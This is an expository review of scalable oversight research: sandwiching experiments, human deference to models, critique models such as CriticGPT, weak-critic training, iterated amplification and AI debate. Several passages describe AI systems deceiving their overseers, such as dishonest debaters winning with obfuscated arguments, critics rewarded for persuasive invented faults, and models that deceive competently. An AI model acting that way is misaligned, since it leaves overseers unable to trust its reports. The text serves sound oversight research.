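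High confidence was a weak guide to which MMLU answers were right. The majority vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions, but only 81% of those answers were correct. They included about 16 of the vote's 22 mistakes, so a developer who trained a reward model only on the most confident labels would keep nearly three quarters of the mistakes. On QuALITY, 88% of the 89 most confident answers were correct, so about 11 of the 14 mistakes would remain.

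One participant checked the model's answers carefully and still got the question wrong. The question was which leadership style had produced the most work in a 1939 psychology experiment. The participant asked about the styles one at a time and reset the conversation in between so the model couldn't see its earlier answers. Each time, the model ranked a democratic or participative style first, though its answers about which came last were inconsistent. The participant chose "democratic", but the correct answer was "authoritarian".

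Other participants also found this kind of cross-examination useful. They learned to ask for separate facts and definitions before an answer, and to trust the model's facts more than its long chains of reasoning or arithmetic. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and searched for them in the story, which let them check the model's claims against the original text.

### How far the result reaches

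The researchers showed participants the correct answer after every question to encourage them to try different strategies. Participants learned little about the subjects from this, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work. But they did learn how often the model was wrong and which strategies worked. A real supervisor of a more capable model would have to judge both without seeing the correct answers.

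Bowman and colleagues also excluded the two strongest participants, which affects the comparison. Alone, one scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY, higher than the average participant with the model. Including them would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY. There was a good reason to leave them out, since a person who outperforms the model isn't a non-expert, but Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that doing so makes it harder to see cases where the model's help is useless.

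The samples were also small. The rise in the MMLU majority vote from 66% to 78% is slightly less than two standard errors, given 100 different questions in each condition. The individual gains are larger and harder to attribute to chance. Bowman and colleagues consider plain interaction too unreliable for high-stakes use, and they don't claim it would be good enough to oversee more capable systems.

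### Deferring to the model

People using a model can score higher than they or the model would alone, even if they can't judge its answers. They only need to answer the questions they know and copy the model on the rest. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data from Bowman's experiment and found signs of this. On MMLU, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were significantly less likely to be right, and a replication found the same pattern. This doesn't show that longer conversations caused mistakes, because people probably ask more about questions they find hard.

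A rough calculation suggests that this strategy could explain the MMLU result but not all of the QuALITY result. On questions with four options, a person who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest scores about 57%, which matches the unaided MMLU result. If that person instead copied the model on the other 57% of questions, and the model got 57.2% of those right, the total would be about 76%, close to the 75.4% that participants scored with the model. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, below the 76.8% that participants achieved. Recchia and colleagues also note that deference doesn't explain why people beat the model on QuALITY, where the two may have contributed different skills.

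The strategy becomes less useful as models improve. If the model already knows everything its supervisor knows, the supervisor has nothing to add. If a model is right 95% of the time, a supervisor who overrules it whenever they feel 90% sure will make the answers worse, even if their confidence is perfectly calibrated. The exception is a supervisor who can pick out the cases where the model is weak.

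### Later experiments with people

Recchia and colleagues designed two studies in which participants would know little about the subject matter. The questions covered law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban, and each had two possible answers. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after a conversation with GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model's initial answers were right 75% of the time. When the model was wrong, participants ended up right in 72 of 192 cases, or 37.5%. To reach 71% overall, they must have been right in about 82% of the cases where the model was right. Compared with accepting all of the model's initial answers, participants gained about 9 points by correcting its errors and lost about 13 by rejecting its correct answers, so they finished 4 points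 below the model.

In 20 of the 72 corrected cases, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation, though its initial answer was different. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions or worked out the answer from what they learned. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a model that deceives competently or is consistently mistaken.

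Half the participants had also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the study found no significant overall benefit. An exploratory analysis suggested that the arguments helped when the model was wrong. Offering a bonus for good questioning strategies made no detectable difference.

The second study gave people more time and let them use the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They read GPT-4's answer to each question, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The freelancers with the list scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without it. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help.

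Online research made both groups more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main study. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the answer did harm, but the comparison gives no sign that it helped.

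### Dividing the work

People may contribute more if they judge only the cases where the model is weak. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, the company's language model. Careful human raters had already labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. An AI rater with a search engine matched these labels 87.7% of the time, against 75.1% for individual participants recruited online and 80.6% for their majority vote.

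Jain and colleagues had the AI rater judge each sentence up to 50 times and used the share of attempts that agreed as its confidence. They accepted its verdict when confidence was above 62% and used the human vote otherwise. The human vote decided only 280 sentences. On those, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI rater 60.5%. Combining the ratings this way raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

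Showing people the AI rater's search results and selected quotations raised combined accuracy to 91.3%. When people also saw its reasoning, verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. The benefit of showing only this evidence disappeared as people gained practice, and the more leading kinds of help became harmful.

This division of work depends on the AI rater being uncertain when it is wrong. At 89.3% accuracy, about 205 sentences still had the wrong verdict. On about 125 of them, the AI rater was confident and the human vote didn't count. A model that was confidently wrong more often would leave more errors that people couldn't correct. Sending people only the doubtful cases still saves them time, which matters when a model produces more than they can read. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no known work on extending human oversight to the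 large volumes of code and experiments that automated AI research would produce.

### Instructions instead of answers

In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) applied sandwiching to software design. A non-expert user asks for a website in one sentence, and the model must write a detailed specification that matches what the user wants. Their system breaks the request into a tree of small decisions and asks the user to choose or rank options. The user can also reply "don't care" or "don't know". The system uses each reply to revise the remaining questions.

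The score is the share of requirements in a hidden target specification that the finished document meets. With GPT-5, the system scored 67.0%, compared with 50.3% for an ordinary conversation. The scores were 55.4% and 35.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 61.8% and 56.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These results come from 37 cases in which one AI model played the user and another scored the documents. Only one hired non-expert used the system, on ten cases, and the scores rose as that person answered more questions.

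Zhou and colleagues also trained the model that asks the questions instead of keeping it fixed, penalising it when simulated users replied "don't care". The average score rose from 52.7% to 53.6%. Adding rewards based on the hidden specification raised it to 55.9%, but a strict sandwiching experiment would withhold that information from the non-experts. Zhou and colleagues' experiment mainly tests whether people can convey what they want. A simulated user who knows the target can recognise a wrong option, whereas the participants who asked about the 1939 experiment or Lojban had no known target to compare answers with.

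### When few experts are ahead of the model

Sandwiching needs experts who outperform the model, and their lead can shrink within months, as the rapid rise in SWE-bench Pro scores suggests. Using an answer key instead of experts is less reliable when a benchmark contains faulty tasks, like the ones OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro. If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect supervisor scores 95%, and some of the model's apparent mistakes are actually errors in the key.

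A narrow gap also makes progress hard to measure. Suppose a model scores 90% on a test where experts score 93.5%. An oversight method that closed 40% of the gap, as on MMLU, would add 1.4 points. With 100 questions, the standard error of a 90% score is 3 points, so people would have to work through several thousand questions with the model for researchers to detect the improvement.

One solution is to weaken the supervisors instead of looking for better experts. Timed QuALITY did this, since the participants could have answered most of the questions if they could have read the whole story. Researchers can withhold time or information from one group and give both to another, provided that someone with full access can settle the answer. But a rushed reader is an imperfect stand-in for someone who lacks the relevant concepts. The rushed reader still knows how to check a quotation, while someone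 who has never heard of a vulnerability doesn't know what to look for.

Another solution is to combine feedback from specialists when no single person can judge the whole task. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses "complementary labels", which mark an answer as wrong without identifying the right one. A heart specialist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out heart disease.

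Such labels can be enough to estimate a model's accuracy. Suppose each question has four options, and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A model that is wrong 30% of the time will choose the excluded option 10% of the time. Researchers can multiply that 10% by three to get the error rate, and so infer an accuracy of 70%. In this example, matching the precision of ordinary labels takes about four times as many questions. The method also overestimates accuracy if specialists tend to exclude the options that are easiest to reject, because a capable model will rarely choose those.

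## Helping the evaluator with smaller tasks and written critiques

Specialists can work together to make a judgement that none of them could make alone. Developers can also split a judgement into smaller questions and let AI systems answer some of them, or have an AI system list an output's faults for a person to check. Both approaches assume that people can reliably judge the smaller piece even when they can't judge the whole.

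### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a training procedure called iterated amplification. A person takes a question, splits it into subquestions and gives these to copies of the model in training. The person then combines the copies' answers, and the model learns to give the combined answer by itself. In the next round, the person works with copies of the improved model and can answer harder questions.

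At first the model's answers are useless, so it can learn only what the person can answer alone. Suppose the person always asks ten subquestions and the model learns perfectly. In the second round, each answer reflects the work of 11 people, because the person draws on ten model answers that each match what the person would have produced alone. In the third round, it reflects the work of 111. The person still only chooses the subquestions and combines the answers. To save labour, a second model learns to imitate the person at this step and produces the training data.

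One of the paper's examples is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. The person might ask which design is more useful, what each would cost and what could go wrong. The question about cost splits into questions about construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. The person decides how to weigh cost against usefulness, and Christiano and colleagues hope the model will learn such value judgements along with the facts. The model can learn even from an inefficient split, such as one where ten copies of the model working together do only 10% better than one.

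The experiments used five toy problems. In one, a rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the model must work out where an item ends up after the rule is applied up to 63 times. A question about twelve applications splits into two questions about six, answered one after the other. The model can first learn to answer questions about two or three applications, which require only looking up the rule, then four to seven, then eight to fifteen, and so on.

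On all five problems, the model learned almost as fast as one trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split questions, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. But a hand-written program split the questions in place of a person, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments therefore give no evidence about whether people can split real tasks.

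### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Jan Leike and colleagues, proposes recursive reward modelling, in which AI helps people with evaluation instead of with answering questions. In the first round, people judge an agent's outputs unaided and a reward model learns from their judgements, as in ordinary RLHF. In the second round, the trained agent helps people judge a new agent that is learning a harder task. The new agent then helps them judge the next one. People give the feedback in every round, but they rely more and more on earlier agents.

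Suppose the final agent's task is to write fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every comparison would be far too slow, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could judge whether an assistant had done it well.

The assistants' tasks must also cover everything that matters. If nobody checks whether the plot makes sense, training can change the plot in any way that raises the other scores. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide the evaluation and another point out what the proposal leaves out. They leave open whether mistakes in one round cause larger ones in the next.

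### Summarising a book in pieces

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried a simple form of both ideas at OpenAI. An algorithm cuts a book into passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarises each one. The algorithm then joins the summaries, typically 10 to 13 at a time, into new texts for the model to summarise. This repeats until a single summary covers the whole book. Each step shortens the text by a factor of five to ten. At a factor of seven, a novel of 100,000 words shrinks to about 14,000 words, then 2,000, then 300.

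When Wu and colleagues trained a model to summarize books, people supervised each step separately. They wrote sample summaries or compared two of the model's, and a reward model learned from the comparisons. For the lowest step, they read a passage of the book. For higher steps, they read only the summaries that the model had to condense, and judged the new summary against those. Wu and colleagues estimate that feedback from people who had read the whole book would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

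"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" tested its model on the 40 most popular books of 2020, none of which the model had seen in training. Two people read each book in full, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. This resembles sandwiching, since people who had read the whole book checked the work of a model trained by people who had seen only parts of books. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, but its summaries were significantly worse than the human ones on average.

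Training on every part of the books was no better than training on the opening passages and the first summary that combined them. The whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than the model's work on any single step, partly because errors carried over from lower steps.

### When the fault lies between the parts

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage, so it summarised the request as a marriage proposal. A labeller who read the same passage could approve that summary, and a labeller at the next step could approve it too, because a proposal is plausible in a novel about courtship. The summary of the book would then be false, even though each labeller's judgement was reasonable given the text they had read.

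The model also omits things that matter. A detail in a mystery may seem trivial until the last chapter, so the model leaves it out of the early summaries. Love or resentment may build up through many small moments, each too minor for a chapter summary, even though together they form a main theme. Wu and colleagues found that the summaries often read like lists of events.

A reader who has all the intermediate summaries can trace a doubtful claim back to its source in the book, but this doesn't help them notice an omission, because there is no claim to trace. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model could learn how to divide the task instead of following a fixed algorithm, though they doubt this would solve every case. A person could ask about growing resentment in every chapter, but only if they already suspected it.

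The transit example has the same weakness. One copy of the model might estimate costs for a train every ten minutes, while another forecasts passenger numbers for a train every five. Both estimates could be correct, but the person would reach the wrong conclusion unless they noticed the mismatch. Splitting a task therefore narrows the judgement gap within each part but can leave it open for questions that depend on several parts. Wu and colleagues consider it an open problem which tasks can be split safely.

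### Critiques of summaries

A written critique points out particular faults in an output while still letting the evaluator see the whole output. In Xing's model, this raises the evaluator's attention where attention matters. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to write critiques by imitating human ones.

In the main experiment, labellers read summaries of some aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and listed as many faults as they could find. Some also saw up to eight critiques written by the model. The summaries came from the model, from people doing the task honestly, or from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw.

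Labellers found about 50% more faults with help than without it, and took only slightly longer. They criticised 78% of the model's own summaries with help, compared with 54% without, and the average rating they gave fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the additional faults were minor, but labellers with help also found more major and critical ones.

A labeller might accept a false criticism, so a longer list of faults isn't necessarily better. The hidden flaws gave the researchers a more reliable test, and labellers found them 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The people who had hidden the flaws judged 71% of the criticisms valid when labellers had help and 73% when they didn't. Help raised the number of valid criticisms per summary from 0.62 to 0.96, so labellers noticed more without becoming much less accurate.

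But the study gives less support to the idea that critiques are easier to judge than answers. People comparing critiques agreed about 75% of the time, the same as people comparing answers. The task was also fairly easy, taking people up to about ten minutes, so the benefit might not carry over to work that people struggle to evaluate.

### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

A model may be able to recognise a bad answer without explaining what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues tested this by sampling two answers to a question and choosing between them in two ways. In discrimination, the model picks the answer it rates as less likely to contain a flaw. In critique, the model criticises both answers, people judge how serious the criticisms are, and the answer with the less serious criticism is chosen. If discrimination picks better answers than critique does, the model has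 detected something that its critiques don't convey.

On summaries, discrimination picked better answers than critique did, and its advantage stayed about the same as models grew. Discrimination also did better on a logic puzzle, but critique did better on addition and a reading test. For most of these artificial tasks, discrimination's advantage may shrink in larger models, so the gap seems to depend on the task.

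The gap on summaries could be a small, measurable case of the latent knowledge that worries ARC. But Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model might instead mark an answer down because it recognises the writing style of a careless labeller. It would then judge the answer correctly without detecting a specific flaw. They also note that critiques can't help when a problem can't be put into words.

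### CriticGPT

Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to criticise code written by ChatGPT. They used RLHF, so the critic learned from people's ratings of critiques instead of imitating human examples.

For most of the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one. They were asked to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, including their own description of the bug. Because they knew about at least one real bug, they could tell whether a critique had found it. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests, probably because people agreed less about which critiques were good.

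The researchers tested CriticGPT on new inserted bugs and on natural bugs that ChatGPT had produced and a human rater had already caught. They compared its critiques with those of contractors who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Inserted bugs | Raters preferred model critiques to human ones over 80% of the time |
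| Natural bugs | Raters preferred model critiques to human ones 63% of the time |
| Bugs found | CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than the contractors |
| False claims | CriticGPT made more than people but fewer than ChatGPT |

The inserted bugs were harder for people to find and more serious on average, which may explain some of the difference in preference rates. The natural bugs are more realistic, but they exclude any that the original raters missed, which are the most important cases for scalable oversight.

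CriticGPT also reviewed answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless, most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, people checked the answer with the critique in front of them, and in 24% of cases they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When second raters worked without a critique, they gave answers that had been called flawless a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and the reviewers may have found some of its criticisms more convincing than they should have. Still, CriticGPT evidently found errors that the first raters had missed.

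### Invented faults

CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false claims and trivial complaints. They could adjust this balance by sampling 28 critiques per program and choosing one by its reward score plus a bonus for each passage it criticised. A larger bonus produced more thorough critiques with more false claims. They don't know which balance would produce the best policy in training.

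False alarms become more of a problem as policies improve. Suppose 10 of 100 programs have a serious bug, and a critic flags 80% of the faulty programs and 30% of the sound ones. It flags 8 faulty programs and 27 sound ones, so 23% of its alarms are justified. If the policy improves until only 2 programs in 100 are faulty, only about 5% of the same critic's alarms are justified. People who check every alarm would spend most of their effort on sound programs and might start to ignore the critic.

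Human reviewers can remove some of the false claims in CriticGPT's critiques. In one condition, contractors received a critique from CriticGPT and edited it. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. The edited critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and much more thorough than those of unassisted contractors. They contained fewer false claims than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than those of unassisted contractors.

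OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reported that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time. According to a company statement in Neowin's *OpenAI bakes "CriticGPT" model to find mistakes in ChatGPT's answers*, a second trainer preferred the assisted critique in more than 60% of cases, so the figure measures preference, not the number of bugs found.

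Raters may also come to accept whatever the critic writes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) warns that raters might always defer to an AI assistant that gives a persuasive explanation with its answer. Jain and colleagues saw similar over-reliance when they showed raters an AI system's reasoning and verdict.

OpenAI said in 2024 that it was beginning to build critics like CriticGPT into its labelling process. McAleese and colleagues had not tested whether this would produce a better policy, because training separate policies with and without assisted raters was too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would improve the training data, but warned that a critic could bias the labels in new, consistent ways and make the policy worse.

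### Weak critics and a stronger model

The critics in these studies were about as capable as the models they criticised, but a supervisor of a more advanced system would be weaker than the system. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a weak model's critiques can help a stronger one. The strong model answers a question, the weak model criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it. The critic only needs to suggest a useful direction, such as checking a condition that the strong model overlooked, and doesn't need to know the right answer.

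With one attempt per question, critiques from a 3.8-billion-parameter model raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond and from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. In a separate test on 60 competition mathematics problems, a stronger pair of models improved from 71.7% to 75.0%, which is two more problems solved. The weaker model in that pair scored 40.0% by itself.

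The researchers also allowed 16 attempts at each question and counted it as correct if any final answer was right. To see how much the quality of a critique matters, they reused one critique for every attempt at a question. Where available, they used a "helpful" critique that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, or a "harmful" critique that had done the reverse.

| Correct within 16 attempts (%) | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
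|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 83.8 | 77.8 |
| New critique for each attempt | 90.4 | 90.8 |
| Helpful critique reused | 92.4 | 90.9 |
| Random critique reused | 87.4 | 88.5 |
| Harmful critique reused | 83.3 | 88.0 |

On GPQA, the harmful critiques removed the whole gain, so the critic's advice mattered. On IFEval, the strong model kept about 10 of its 13 points even with harmful critiques. Much of that gain may come from a second chance to answer. The comparison doesn't include a strong model that revises without a critique, which would have settled the question. Counting the best of 16 attempts also requires an answer key, so a user without one wouldn't know which answer to choose.

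### Training on the critiques

Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to answer without the critic, using a method they call on-policy critique distillation. In each round, the strong model writes eight answers to a question, the weak model criticises them and the strong model revises them. The researchers keep a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique meets a rubric's standards for relevance and usefulness.

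A frozen copy of the strong model, with the critique in its input, then acts as the teacher. The student is the same model without the critique. Training makes the student's predictions more like the teacher's by minimising, at each token of the original answer,

KL(student given the question and answer so far, teacher given the same text and the critique)

The student can learn from the critique's effect on the teacher without seeing the critique. After each round, the improved student writes new answers, and the critic comments on the new mistakes in them.

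On IFEval, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. The researchers also tested a smaller pair of models on 121 GPQA science questions that they had kept out of training. Accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% in the best round, then fell to 39.3% by the last. The researchers chose the best round using results on those same questions, so the 42.7% figure probably overstates the gain.

The filter also limits what the training result can show about oversight. The model learns from the weak critic's advice only when that advice leads to a correct answer, so somebody must already know which answers are correct. The reported training results also don't compare the method with training on the weak model's own answers, so they don't show that a weak supervisor does better as a critic than as a labeller.

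### What supervises the critic

Every critic needs its own training signal. Saunders and colleagues trained theirs on examples of human critiques. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) instead rewards a model for writing critiques that resemble human ones, but its measure of resemblance is only 85.71% accurate, which makes training unstable. Good human critiques are also expensive, and even a model that imitated them perfectly would have trouble pointing out faults that people don't notice.

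Human ratings allow a critic to go beyond what people would write, but they can also reward persuasion. Suppose a program has a subtle bug, and 60% of the time raters prefer a critique that invents a dramatic fault to one that describes the real bug. Training would amplify that preference, as it does with answers, so the critiques would become more convincing and less accurate. The raters would then need help judging the critic for the same reason they needed help judging the program.

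Raters are also unlikely to penalise a critic for leaving out a fault they don't know about. Inserting bugs helps with both problems, because a contractor who planted a bug can't easily be fooled about it and will notice if the critique misses it. But planting a bug doesn't help the contractor judge the critic's other claims about the program. The method also covers only bugs that a person can invent and describe. McAleese and colleagues note that real bugs can be spread over many lines and hard to explain, and they did not study bugs of this kind.

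Researchers can instead use correct answers, where they exist, to supervise the critic. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a teacher model sees the reference answer before it criticises a student's wrong solution. The student keeps its solution up to the last criticised paragraph and rewrites the rest using the critique. The teacher can compare the solution with a known answer, but the method works only on questions that somebody has already answered. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) argues that research on critiques also needs long solutions in which experts have identified the specific errors, and such labels are expensive and slow to produce.

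For writing and other tasks without a correct answer, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) rewards a critique only if it identifies a real weakness, the writing model follows it and the criticised aspect improves. This prevents a critic from being rewarded for unrelated improvements. But a person or another model still has to judge whether the weakness was real and the revision was better.

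*ReCrit* (2026) found that changing an answer to a scientific question in response to criticism doesn't always improve it. In one case, a model fine-tuned on examples had learned to change its answers but not when to do so, and it made unjustified changes more often than corrections.

People could also evaluate critiques of critiques. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested this with exam questions that people answered less accurately than the AI models did. On mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam, one model's initial answers were 46.1% accurate. People who criticised those answers reached 53.1% accuracy, and people at the next level, who worked from critiques, reached 56.3%.

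People also became more confident at higher levels, but Bowman's participants had become overconfident on MMLU when they worked with a model. The exam questions had an answer key, so the researchers could tell whether the extra level of criticism helped. Without a key, a persuasive critique at the top level could mislead people just as a persuasive answer could. Debate is meant to prevent this by rewarding a rival AI system for exposing false claims.

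## Debate in theory

In a debate, two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge who knows less than they do, and each can gain reward only if the other loses it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this method, which rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

### The game

Both debaters see the question, and each chooses an answer and states it. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge picks the debater who gave the most information that is true and useful. The debaters may give the same answer, so the rules don't force either debater to defend a false one. After training, developers can use a debater's initial answer without running the debate.

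Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which the judge prefers. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The debaters don't list every beach and temperature. A debater loses if they drop an argument to start another, for instance by switching to Hawaii.

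A debate with two possible replies at each of n steps has 2^n possible lines of argument. With 20 steps there are 1,048,576 lines, but the judge reads only one, made up of 20 statements. If both debaters play well, this line is evidence about all the others, since a debater with a better reply would have used it. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the stronger player.

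### A dispute that ends in one check

One of the paper's examples is counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. The rules require her to split her count between the two halves of the range. Bob disputes one half, and she must split that count too.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's split | True split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
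| 0–15 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 15 |

The judge checks that Alice's sums add up and that 15 is 3 × 5, so Bob wins. If Alice had answered six and split her count honestly, Bob would have had no false half to dispute. Each round halves the range, so a count over a million numbers takes about 20 rounds and still ends with the judge checking one number.

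### The complexity result

Irving and colleagues generalise this by replacing the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. By itself, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. If one AI system supplies evidence and the judge checks it, the two together can answer the questions in NP, where every "yes" has a proof that is quick to check.

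With two debaters and a polynomial number of turns, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long. The proof relies on the known fact that any such problem can be turned into a game where the first player can force a win exactly when the answer is "yes". To force a win, Alice, the first debater, must have an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge decides for her.

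Applying the result to real debates requires several assumptions:

- The judge makes no mistakes in applying the rules or in settling the last disputed statement.
- The judge lets one exposed flaw decide the debate, even if the losing side also made convincing points.
- The debaters have unlimited computing power, so they can always find the best statement.
- Both debaters play optimally, however they came to do so.

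Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The third assumption caused the first serious difficulty. Bob can dispute the right half of the range only if he knows how many primes it contains, and for very large ranges no known method could count them in a reasonable time.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They found and closed several loopholes. For example, a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. They addressed this with cross-examination. For AI debaters, this means the opponent can question a saved copy of the debater that has no information about which part of the argument was disputed. If the debater later changes the meaning, it contradicts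 the copy.

Barnes and Christiano (2020) found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. For example, a false conclusion might rest on a hundred plausible steps, all of them necessary. One step is wrong, but neither debater can find it. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, perhaps from experience with similar problems, but can say only that each step has a 1% chance of being the wrong one.

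Now suppose another conclusion is true and all of its hundred steps are right. A dishonest critic can make exactly the same complaint.

| | False conclusion | True conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's claim | All hundred steps are right | All hundred steps are right |
| Critic's claim | One step is wrong, but I can't find it | One step is wrong, but I can't find it |
| Chance that a randomly chosen step is right | 99% | 100% |
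| Honest debater | The critic | The defender |

Suppose an argument has a hundred steps, one of which is wrong, and the honest critic can't tell which. If the judge checks one step at random and sides with the defender when that step is right, the critic wins only one debate in a hundred, and training would reward obfuscation. If the judge sides with the critic instead, anybody can defeat a long, true argument by alleging a hidden flaw. Checking 50 steps gives only an even chance of finding the wrong one. A judge could check all hundred, but debate is meant for arguments with far more steps than anyone could check.

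In an example from number theory, a dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048, a very large number used in cryptography, has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. A quick test shows that RSA-2048 is not prime, so the opponent knows that at least one claim is false. But knowing which one would help to factor RSA-2048, which nobody knows how to do. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work in practice, because the honest debater could explain why a missing factor is hard to find. They were more worried by their physics debates, where they found no way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones.

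They describe a general method for constructing such arguments. The debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues for this claim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats the process. Eventually the debater either is defending something true or has enough false claims to support almost anything.

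Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. An expert may rely on concepts and experience that a layperson lacks, so an argument the judge can follow may be much longer than the expert's own reasoning. One honest argument in the physics debates had about 30 parts when it was less than half complete. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single part, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable.

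They conclude that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA. These are roughly the conclusions whose full argument is short enough for the debaters to write down and have checked, so debate loses the exponential advantage it had in theory. The problem also affects iterated amplification, where a person may combine answers to subquestions that the model can't really answer.

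### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The method is called doubly efficient because the judge also does far less work than either debater.

One mathematical model of debate treats human judgement as a black box that answers the questions put to it. Earlier methods let a weak checker verify the work of one powerful system, but only if the task is defined in exact code. The main theorems behind those methods fail when the task depends on a black box, but having two systems compete makes efficient checking possible again.

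In the simplest protocol, one debater, Alice, writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. The other debater, Bob, points to a step he claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. For example, if an AI system drafted a contract, a human rater would need to see only a small, fixed number of sentences.

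In the hundred-step argument, Bob can find the wrong step by predicting what a person would say about each one, which takes at most a hundred predictions. This works because the rules exclude steps that merely look plausible, and because the theorem assumes that debaters predict human judgements accurately. If a step is too hard for a person to check, Alice must break it down further.

The drawback is that Alice must write out her whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful system may reach a conclusion quickly even when no human-checkable argument of polynomial length exists for it. The protocol can't help the judge assess such conclusions.

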